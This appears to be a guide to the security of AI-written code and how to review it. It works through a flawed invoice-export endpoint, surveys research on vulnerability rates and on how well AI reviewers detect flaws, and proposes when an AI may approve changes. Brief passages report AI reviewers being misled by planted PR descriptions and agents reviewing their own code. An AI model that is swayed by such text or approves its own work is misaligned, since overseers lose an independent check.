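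Security guidance can help more when it is specific to the task. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B wrote safe C++ code in 94.4% of cases when given an analysis of the task's own risks, and in 14.1% when given advice about randomly chosen weaknesses.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave models written security requirements that a program had selected to fit each task. One of the tests was BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete server applications and researchers then attack them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one application for each of 28 tasks:

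| Prompt | Working applications | Working, and no attack succeeded | Share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Task and written requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Task and the weaknesses that the attacks target | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The share rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of applications that were both working and secure rose by only one, because fewer applications worked. Some of these failures were arguably improvements. One application failed because it required passwords of eight characters and the functional test used "pass1". Of the six applications that worked only without the requirements, four failed because they were stricter than the tests allowed, and two contained real mistakes. A team that adds security rules to its prompts therefore needs to check that its tests follow the same rules.

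The experiment was small, with one attempt per task, and Farinha tested a requirements manual that he had written himself. But the results suggest that models can often write safer code than they do by default. For the shop's invoice page, it would help to state in the prompt that customers may open only their own invoices.

### When a model keeps revising its code

People often ask a model to improve its code several times. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested how this affects security. GPT-4o revised each of ten C and Java programs ten times in a row with each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions. Scanners and experts had found no vulnerabilities in the original programs, and nobody corrected the code between rounds.

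Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. Counting all severities, the average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The kind of prompt made a big difference:

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities over all rounds |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Faster code | 124 |
| "Better" code | 67 |
| More secure code | 38 |

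When asked to make one program faster, the model removed a check on the size of the input in the first round. Such checks take time, and the prompt mentioned only speed and keeping the same functionality. Requests for security also introduced flaws, for instance when the model replaced standard cryptography with its own version. Programs that became more complex tended to gain more vulnerabilities, so part of the increase may come from having more code.

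GPT-4o is an old model, and ten rounds without any human correction is a worst case. Surikov's newer experiment shows that revision can also help if the model is told what to fix. When the Claude models received a list of possible flaws from another model, the number of scanner findings fell by 42% on average. When they also received the scanners' own reports, it fell by 57%, though this figure may overstate the improvement because the same scanners checked the result. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a type of finding that hadn't been there before. A clean scan of the first draft is therefore weak evidence that the fifth is secure, and a team should rerun its security tests and scanners after the last revision.

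### Whether people write safer code

None of these results shows that machine-written code is less secure than human code. Veracode reports no results for human programmers on its tasks, Schreiber and Tippe didn't scan a matching set of human-written files, and Rabbi and colleagues selected only agents' PRs. Human code of the same kind and difficulty might have failed as often.

SusVibes starts from human code, but it can't fairly compare agents with human programmers because it includes only features that people first wrote with a vulnerability. The original programmers would therefore score 100% for working code and 0% for security. An agent that scores 37% has avoided some of their mistakes, but this doesn't show that it writes safer code than people in general.

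Trent repeats a claim that machine-written code has 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code and attributes it to "secondary analyses" of Veracode's data. Trent doesn't name these analyses, and Veracode's own summaries of the 2026 report contain no such comparison. The number shouldn't be used until someone can show where it comes from.

Schreiber and Tippe describe two experiments that compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't, and the results disagree. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, people with AI help did better. Both experiments date from the period of early code-completion models, and both tested people working with a model rather than an agent that writes the whole change.

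A convincing test would give current agents and professional programmers the same tasks and apply the same attacks to both sets of solutions, without telling the judges who wrote each solution. Until someone does this on a large scale, it is reasonable to say that machine-written code often contains vulnerabilities, but not that it contains more than human code does.

### More flaws per line, or more lines

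A team that uses a language model can end up with more vulnerabilities even if machine-written code is as secure as human code, because the team produces more code. Trent cites an analysis by the security company Apiiro in which AI-assisted development led to a 322% increase in the number of ways for a user to gain extra permissions. It's impossible to tell whether the code became riskier per line without knowing how much more of it those teams wrote.

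Measuring vulnerabilities per line can also make wordy code look safe. Suppose a programmer writes a feature in 100 lines, with an average of 0.10 vulnerabilities, and an agent writes it in 200 lines, with an average of 0.15. The agent's code has 25% fewer vulnerabilities per line but 50% more per feature. For a team with a fixed list of features to build, vulnerabilities per feature is the better measure.

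The number that reaches customers also depends on review and testing:

released vulnerabilities = L × r × (1 − d)

Here L is the number of lines, r the average number of vulnerabilities per line, and d the detection rate. A team that writes 10,000 lines a month with one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, and finds 80% of them, releases two vulnerabilities a month. If agents triple the amount of code and nothing else changes, it releases six. To get back to two, the team would have to cut vulnerabilities per line by two thirds or raise its detection rate to about 93%. If its reviewers are already short of time, the detection rate is more likely to fall.

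## Reviewing a machine-written change, step by step

A reviewer with little time can do the quick checks first and save close reading for the few lines where a mistake would do the most harm. No study has tested the whole procedure below. Experiments support some of its steps, and the others are based on judgement.

Suppose someone at the online shop tells a coding agent to "add an endpoint that exports a customer's invoices". An endpoint is a web address at which a program answers requests. The agent submits this:

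```
@get("/customers/<customer_id>/invoices/export")
@login_required
def export_invoices(customer_id):
    invoices = find_invoices(customer_id)
    return as_spreadsheet(invoices)
```

The second line turns away anyone who hasn't logged in. The function then takes the customer number from the web address, looks up that customer's invoices and returns them as a spreadsheet. It never checks that the number belongs to the person asking, so customer 17 can download customer 18's invoices by changing one digit. The agent also wrote a test, which passes:

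```
def test_export():
    log_in(customer=17)
    reply = get("/customers/17/invoices/export")
    assert reply.status == 200
    assert "INV-1001" in reply.text
```

Status 200 is the web's code for success, and INV-1001 is one of customer 17's invoices.

### Step 1: Sort the change by risk

The reviewer first spends a minute considering the worst thing the change could do if it were wrong. Any change that touches logins, permissions, money or personal data, or adds a new package, gets the full procedure, however short it is. A new sentence on a help page needs only a glance. Changes that could do permanent harm, such as leaking invoices, deserve more effort than changes that could only break an export, which the shop can switch off in seconds.

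Reviewers could instead sort PRs by size, which a tool can do automatically. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to predict which agents' PRs would end up in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. It used only information available at submission, such as the number of lines and the types of file. In projects outside its training data, it ranked a PR from the top fifth above one from the rest about 83% of the time. A model based on the PR's description did hardly better than chance.

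Such a forecast can help a team plan its week, but the number of comments doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. The invoice export is five lines long, so a filter based on size would let it through.

Size still matters because complexity can make errors harder to catch. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling a revision as written by an AI or a human made no clear difference. If a risky change is also large, the reviewer should ask for it in smaller pieces before reading any of it.

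### Step 2: Compare the change with what someone asked for

The reviewer should read the original request before the agent's summary of its work, because a misunderstanding of the task will usually affect the summary as well as the code. Reviewers seem to be aware of this problem. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent. Working out the intent from the PR description came first for human-written PRs, with an average rank of 2.98, but its average rank fell to 4.01 for AI-written ones. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

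In the invoice example, the code does exactly what the request says, but the request doesn't say who may export the invoices. If the reviewer asks who may and may not export them, the answer might be that customers may export their own invoices and support staff may export anyone's. Comparing the five lines of code with that rule takes less than a minute and shows that the code doesn't enforce it. This step can catch the flaw only if the reviewer asks about something the request leaves out.

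The question is worth asking about any change that returns or alters someone's data. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview and observation study of 15 professional engineers, found that AI assistants leave out security constraints unless someone explicitly asks for them.

This step needs more time when the request was a single sentence, or when the change touches files the request gives no reason to touch. If the export PR also altered the login code, the reviewer should find out why before going further. The step needs less time when the request came with examples and expected results. It also helps if the reviewer knows the project. Of the 158 respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* who found AI-written PRs harder to approve, 40.5% gave missing project context as a reason, such as business rules that nobody had written down.

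### Step 3: Have the submitter go first

Before a colleague reviews the change, the person submitting it should read all of it, be able to explain it, and show evidence that it works. The largest study of what reviewers find helpful, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), supports this order. The researchers interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company, then surveyed 2,590 of its developers in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

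The survey asked how often people ran into various problems, and whether this was more or less often than before AI-assisted coding. Each question went to only some of the respondents, between 242 and 905 people.

| Problem | Meet it at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
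| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

PR descriptions have improved, probably because agents write them, while authors have become less able to explain their own changes. A good description is therefore weaker evidence now that someone understands the code. Interviewees described authors who just passed review comments on to an agent. One said that every PR now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's, because they could no longer tell how much attention the author had given it.

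Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies had helped most, apart from using AI to review. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with an AI tool, which 27% of respondents put among their top two. The next most popular were telling reviewers what the author intended (26%) and writing down undocumented knowledge about the code (19%). Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review.

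The three most popular remedies all happen before a reviewer opens the PR. An author who finds a mistake can fix it while the task is still fresh. A reviewer who finds the same mistake has to understand it, describe it, wait for a new version and read that too. Interviewees also thought it was fairer for authors to check first. One wanted them to do so "before you're asking my time to review the code the robot wrote".

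These ratings are opinions from one company, and they don't show that self-review lets fewer flaws through. People rated only remedies they had used or seen, which favours common ones. Self-review was familiar to 41% of respondents and stated intent to 36%, and about two thirds or more of the people who knew each one put it in their top two. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions were familiar to only 12% of respondents, but 10% put them in their top two, a higher share of those who knew them.

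For a change that handles personal data, the submitter should show the system refusing a forbidden request, as well as showing that the feature works. A screenshot of customer 17's own spreadsheet would prove that the export works, but not that customer 17 is kept out of customer 18's data. A submitter who tested that here would see customer 18's invoices appear and catch the flaw before it reached a reviewer.

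### Why the submitter's word is not enough

Someone's assurance that code is secure is weak evidence, even if they have read the code. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 47 people were given five security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a message or opening only files inside a permitted folder. Of the 47, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model. They wrote insecure solutions more often than the others on four of the five tasks, yet were more likely to believe their solutions were secure.

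The model behind that result is now obsolete, and 85% of the participants were students. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection and to get permission to read a user's Gmail inbox.

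Copilot helped people write working code but made no significant difference to its security. The experiment used different tasks and a different model, so it isn't a strict replication, but it doesn't support the idea that an assistant makes code less secure. The concern about confidence still has support, because many participants didn't recognise that their code was still insecure, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that they would assess security. Only two mentioned security in their prompts. Developers may overrate the security of their code with or without an assistant, and either way a reviewer should ask for a demonstration that the code is secure.

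### Step 4: Run the automated checks

The server now runs the tests, static analysis, a search for passwords and keys in the code, and a comparison of any new packages with the approved list. These checks take hardly any human time, so even low-risk changes should go through them. If a check fails, the PR goes back unread. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of respondents had used or seen a rule that a PR must be ready, for example with a passing build, before anyone asks for a review.

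The invoice export passes its one test and the scans. The test runs all five lines, so coverage is 100%, and scanners generally don't detect missing permission checks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on machine-written code, reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly on BaxBench, the benchmark of server applications.

Reviewers already give passing tests less weight when a model wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* asked people what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. Tests of the risky behaviour were the answer for 41.0% when the PR was human-written and 23.8% when it was AI-written. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases was 28.5% for human-written PRs and 55.2% for AI-written ones.

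A team can make the automated checks stricter by adding rules. The shop could make the build fail if any endpoint takes a customer number without calling the function that checks permissions. Writing that rule might take an afternoon, which is too long for one endpoint but worthwhile for fifty.

### Step 5: Read the parts that decide who gets what

Close reading comes next, starting with the lines that an attacker would care about.

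| Part | What to look for | In the invoice export |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | How the program knows who is asking | The login line, which works |
| Permissions | A comparison between this person and the data they want | Missing |
| Outside input | Where each value from outside ends up | The customer number goes from the address straight into the lookup |
| Secrets | Passwords, keys or personal data in code, logs and error messages | None |
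| Dependencies | New packages, who publishes them and whether the change needs them | None |

This is the step that should catch the flaw if nobody has asked the right question earlier. The reviewer follows the customer number from the web address to the database and looks for the line that compares it with the person who logged in. They can't stop at the five changed lines, because the comparison could be inside `find_invoices`. If that function returned only the invoices that the current user may see, the export would be safe. Here it doesn't, so the reviewer asks for two more lines before the lookup:

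```
    if not may_view(current_user, customer_id):
        refuse()
```

How long this takes depends on how far the reviewer has to follow each value. Checking code that calls one familiar function takes a few minutes, but following a value through four unfamiliar functions can take an hour, and asking someone who knows them may be quicker. If the change touches none of the five parts, the reviewer can go straight to the main logic and read it as carefully as its risk warrants.

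### How often reviewers find vulnerabilities

Two online experiments suggest that reviewers usually miss a flaw like this one. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 146 people, most of them professional developers, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Some got a version with an SQL injection vulnerability. Others got one with a missing limit on a number, which let users benefit by entering a negative amount. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

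In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered website users. The code had two planted vulnerabilities. One group got no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues.

| Planted flaw | Experiment | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2021 | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
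| Missing limit on a number | 2021 | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password and email address written to an error log | 2022 | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated method for scrambling passwords | 2022 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

For the 2021 experiment, the last column includes the people who had already found the flaw before the warning.

Reviewers are much more likely to find security flaws when one sentence in their instructions asks them to look for them. *Less is More* reports that this made reviewers "eight times" more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the flaw in password scrambling roughly tripled, and the share who found the logged password rose about fifteenfold from almost nothing.

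The missing limit is the closest match to the invoice export, because in both, every line looks reasonable and the fault is a missing check. Two thirds of the reviewers never found it, even when they knew the code had a vulnerability. Eight of them mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. If a third of reviewers find such a flaw, at least one of two reviewers working independently would find it just over half the time, and less often if they tend to overlook the same things.

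Two further groups in the 2022 experiment got the security instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with seven questions that all applied to the code. Neither checklist improved detection significantly, so the five-part table above doesn't guarantee detection either, especially if reviewers merely tick it off. Requiring reviewers to write down the line where the permission check happens may help, because they can't do that if the check is missing, but this is untested.

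More time helps reviewers find some flaws. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither made a significant difference for the outdated hashing method, MD5. This is probably because reviewers can find a logged password by tracing what ends up in the log, but they have to know already that MD5 is unsafe. For cryptography, the reviewer's knowledge therefore matters more than extra time.

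The researchers wrote the code in both experiments, and participants were reviewing a stranger's change for a study, so the percentages won't carry over exactly to machine-written code at work. Reviewers at work may also be more tired and rushed.

### Step 6: Check that the tests could fail

A test finds the same flaw every time it runs, which no reviewer can promise. This one would have caught the missing check:

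```
def test_cannot_export_another_customers_invoices():
    add_invoice(customer=18, number="INV-2001")
    log_in(customer=17)
    reply = get("/customers/18/invoices/export")
    assert reply.status == 403
    assert "INV-2001" not in reply.text
```

Status 403 means the server refused the request. On the agent's original code, the server returns 200 and the test fails. With the two new lines added, the test passes. Someone should run the test before adding the lines and again afterward, because a test that has never failed might pass even when the code is wrong.

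Such a test can pass even when the code is faulty. If customer 18 has no invoices, a test that only checks that INV-2001 is absent will pass on the faulty code. Some websites return status 404, "not found", so that strangers can't learn which customer numbers exist. A test that expects 404 will also pass if its author mistyped the address. Running the test on the faulty version exposes both mistakes.

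The reviewer can check the agent's own test by breaking the code on purpose. If the reviewer makes `find_invoices` return an empty list, `test_export` fails, as it should. If the reviewer deletes the line that requires a login, `test_export` still passes, because the test logs in first. The PR therefore needs a test that the endpoint rejects requests without a login as well. It also needs a test that support staff can export any customer's invoices, or a later fix could lock them out without anyone noticing.

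People interviewed by Newman and colleagues complained that AI-written tests could be empty or fitted too closely to the code. The survey doesn't show that testing has become worse overall, and one interviewee suggested that more pull requests now include tests.

Breaking the code by hand takes a few minutes per change. For low-risk code, checking one important test this way is enough. For permissions and payments, the reviewer should check every rule this way, or have a mutation testing tool check the changed lines. Either way, a person has to think of the forbidden requests to test.

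### Step 7: Approve, return or start again

If the reviewer can name everything that needs fixing, they should send the change back with a list. For the invoice export, the list includes the rule about who may export, the failing test, and the two missing lines. After the correction, the automated checks and security tests run again, because a model's repairs can introduce new flaws.

Sometimes it is better to discard the change and have the agent write a new one, such as when the approach is wrong, nobody can explain how the code works, or each correction causes another problem. Generating a new version takes little effort, but it needs a new review. If a full review takes 40 minutes and checking a correction takes 10, sending the change back is quicker only if it needs fewer than four rounds of correction. The best time to discard a change is when the reviewer compares it with the request,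 before the full review.

Whoever starts again should first improve the request. If it still leaves out who is allowed to export the invoices, the next version may well have the same flaw in different code.

A reviewer may also run out of time with one part still unclear. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 19.8% of respondents would typically approve a human-written PR in this state and note the doubt, and 19.4% would block it until someone resolved the question. For an AI-written PR, 5.5% would approve and 43.9% would block. The decision should depend more on what the unclear part does than on whether a person or a model wrote it. A reviewer can approve a change despite doubt about a variable's name, but shouldn't approve the export without establishing whether `find_invoices` checks the owner.

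Approval means a named person is satisfied with the change and knows who will maintain it. In the same survey, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing an AI-written PR, about twice the share for human-written ones.

### Signs that review is failing

A rising share of approvals without comments is the easiest sign to measure, although a single such approval proves little. These approvals are more worrying if they are common on changes to permissions or payments, or if the approver can't explain afterwards what the change does.

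Another sign is a large change that someone approved within minutes. A reviewer who approves an 800-line PR four minutes after opening it has spent at most 0.3 seconds a line on average. The team should first rule out innocent explanations, such as a file that a tool generated or a reviewer who had already read the code with its author. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3% of agents' PRs were merged almost at once, and these were typically small. Some developers may have read the code in the agent's window before opening the PR, but the record can't show whether they did.

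A reviewer who leaves comments may still not have considered what the code does, especially if the comments concern only names, spacing and wording. One participant who missed the logged password in the 2022 experiment explained that they had been looking at structure and readability instead of security. Automatic tools can handle most style problems, so comments on style alone add little.

Some comments on PRs aren't reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 PRs by agents with 5,574 by people in the same open-source projects. People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' PRs and 31% of the human ones. However, 26% of the human comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human PRs. The remaining comments included bare thanks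 and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A team that counts substantive reviews should leave these out.

Who reviews the change also matters. In a separate analysis of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' PRs, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5% for human PRs. That developer's reading is valuable, but it is the submitter's check from step 3 and should be counted separately from a second person's review.

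Studies disagree about whether scrutiny is getting better or worse, and a team can't infer its own trend from them. The same analysis found that the share of agents' merged PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written PRs, about 14%, by early 2026. It also cites Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

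The team can measure its detection rate directly by occasionally submitting a change with a planted flaw, using a safeguard to prevent it from being merged. The invoice export would be a good candidate. Reviewers should know that the team does this, and the results should not count against individuals. If they find 9 of 20 planted flaws, the rate is 45%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

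## Deciding what AI reviewers may approve

People miss many flaws in review, so an AI reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it only comments on PRs, a person still makes the decision, but if it can approve them, some changes may go out that nobody has read. Some teams already let AI reviewers approve PRs, including the company He and colleagues studied, where the share of PRs with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

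### How an AI reviewer works

Static analysis applies fixed rules, so it gives the same result on the same code every time but finds only the problems that someone wrote a rule for.

An AI reviewer works without such rules. It typically gets the changed lines, the PR's title and description, and a copy of the whole project. It opens related files, searches for code that uses the changed functions, and sometimes runs the program or its tests. Then it lists problems, usually with the most serious first, or approves the PR. On the invoice export, it could find that other endpoints call `may_view` and this one doesn't.

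An AI reviewer's answer can change from one run to the next, however, and the material it reads can mislead it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) records how agents carried out 1,000 reviews. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, so they mostly worked by reading and searching. They sometimes accepted a misleading PR description or code comment as true, which is a particular risk when an agent wrote the description.

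### The case for relying on AI reviewers

Supporters of AI review point out that a model can read every line of every change without getting tired. In the tests by Yang, He and colleagues, an Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

Models also find serious flaws that experts have overlooked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw.

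Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview finds many more vulnerabilities than earlier models would have, because spending on the search also rose sharply. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that had already been heavily audited and scanned with other AI tools. Its clearer advantages over earlier models are fewer false alarms and better judgment of how serious a flaw is.

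These organisations were searching existing code, with up to $100 million in free model use between them. Their results show what a model can find with a large budget, which may be much more than it finds in a ten-minute review.

### The comparison with compilers

Some people go further and argue that nobody needs to read the code if the other safeguards are good enough. Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their programs into processor instructions that hardly anyone inspects. *Should humans still review all your code?* (Holkeri, 2026) discusses this precedent and reports that some companies run large systems on partly or mostly unread code. Holkeri works for Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. GitLab's *Non-Linear Productivity* argues that it matters less whether people find code readable if agents will be reading and changing it.

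Holkeri replies that a compiler is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input, and that people have had decades to verify this. Holkeri thinks machine-written code is a long way from that.

Determinism is probably the less important difference. A model made to give the same answer to the same prompt every time might still leave out the permission check every time. A compiler also has a specification. The language definition fixes what each instruction means, so anyone can show that a translation is wrong. The request "Add an endpoint that exports a customer's invoices" has no such definition. Code that lets customers export each other's invoices would fit the request, and only someone who knows the business can rule it out. The comparison therefore works better for properties written down precisely, such as "the program never crashes", than for one business's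 rules.

GitLab, which sells a platform for developing software, wants to remove people from the process eventually. First, it wants fixed automatic checks, evidence that a change works, and a way to release the change within minutes to a defined group of customers without affecting anyone else. In the near term, it expects its staff may spend more time on review. Teams that stop reading code sooner are betting, as Holkeri puts it, that future models can untangle whatever today's models build.

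### How many known flaws AI reviewers find

For their benchmark, Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before merging, and the rest were reported and fixed after merging. The researchers restored each project to its earlier state and counted a bug as found if one of an agent's first five comments identified it. They did this work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

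Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. On another 800 bugs from two very large private repositories, the agents' results were up to 25.5% lower. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The agents also did worse on large PRs and on minor bugs. The invoice export is a short change with a severe flaw, which should help an AI reviewer, but the reviewer has to look beyond the changed lines to confirm it.

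*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. On average, they found 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors, which resemble a missing permission check more than memory errors do.

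A model got credit only if it correctly explained the vulnerability's cause. In 68% of the misses, it had commented on the right file but described a different problem. A person who reads such a comment may look more closely and find the vulnerability, but a coding agent may fix only the problem described and resubmit the PR with the vulnerability still in it.

Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest systems they tested found only about a third of known defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but they got no credit for finding other real problems. The benchmarks also used different bugs, models and grading, so a team can't assume its own detection rate will match any of these figures.

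False alarms matter too, because someone has to check them. Yang, Yang and colleagues also had the models review versions of the changes that no longer contained the vulnerability. Opus 5.5 still reported a problem in 85.3% of them. Some of these reports may describe other real flaws, but the study didn't measure how many. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models can over-criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

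### What happens in real projects

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the largest study of AI review in use, covers 1.02 million PRs from 207 open-source projects. It found that decisions came faster after AI agents joined the reviewing, but review quality did not improve. The time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand changed lines in one group of projects and by 4.5 days in another. A third group, which had adopted AI review early and heavily, showed no significant change.

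The study measured quality by counting six warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a wait of more than two days, rather than bugs that reached users. The main increase was in reliance on one reviewer, defined as the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's PRs. It affected 16% of the PRs that only people reviewed and 53% of those that an AI agent helped to review. An AI reviewer that comments on every PR meets this definition however good it is. The study therefore offers no evidence that AI review improves code, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

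*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers adopted reviewers' code suggestions in 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. But the agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each. Of the 383 unadopted agent suggestions the researchers examined, 28.7% were wrong. For another 24.0%, the developer applied a different fix, so the agent had probably found a real problem.

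More than 95% of the AI agents' review comments concerned defects or code improvements. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were about understanding it, for example asking why the author had removed something. A team that relies on AI reviewers loses most of these questions. Its workload may not ease much either, since Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review still had difficulty with the volume of PRs.

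### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

A team might add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they still miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general,

share missed by both = m × s,

where m is the share that the first reviewer misses and s is the share of those flaws that the second one also misses. When errors are correlated, s is higher than the second reviewer's usual miss rate.

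Results from Yang, Yang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. The last column below gives the number of vulnerabilities that the models in each row would all have missed if their errors had been independent.

| Models | Missed, out of 265 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol alone | 63 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 | 27 | 3 or 4 |
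| All eight models | 23 | Fewer than 1 |

Using GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its successor caught only four more vulnerabilities than the successor alone. Adding models from other companies helped much more, but the models' errors were still far from independent. The models may have learned from similar data, or some flaws may be hard for every reviewer to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem.

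People and models also tend to miss the same bugs. In the benchmark by Yang, He and colleagues, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of the bugs that the reviewers had missed. The researchers calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that people would find the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments, which may not be true. The researchers also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

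A model may be most likely to miss mistakes when it reviews its own code, just as the tests it writes can repeat those mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. Giving the reviewer a specification, such as who may export invoices, may therefore help more than adding a second model.

Self-review is nevertheless common. Kerner (2026), in VentureBeat's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. Of the 377 engineers and leaders surveyed in the US and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if readers worry about self-review. In public projects, Zhong and colleagues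 found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewer was the same agent that wrote the code.

A second review by the same model has some value. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between findings from runs of the same model, so a second run does produce new findings, though some may be false alarms.

### A rule for approval without a person

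An AI reviewer will miss some flaws, so it should approve changes without human review only where the team can tolerate the harm a missed flaw could cause. That depends on how bad the worst plausible result would be (consequence), whether the team could undo the harm (reversibility), and how many customers or how much of the rest of the system the flaw would affect before someone noticed (reach).

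Reverting the code doesn't always undo the harm, since the shop can't take back invoices that a stranger has already downloaded. Reach is the easiest of the three to reduce, because a team can release a change to a few customers first.

A change should qualify for automatic approval only if it is acceptable on all three counts. In the online shop, the rule might work like this:

| Change | Worst plausible harm | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Who approves |
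|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | A confusing sentence | Yes, in minutes | Readers of one page | AI reviewer |
| New order of product recommendations | Some lost sales | Mostly, by switching back | 1% of customers at first | AI reviewer |
| New rounding in a shared price function | Wrong invoices | Only by correcting each one | Every order | A person |
| Deletion of old customer accounts | Lost data | Only from a backup | Possibly every customer | A person |
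| Invoice export | Leaked personal data | No | Every customer with invoices | A person who knows the permission rules |

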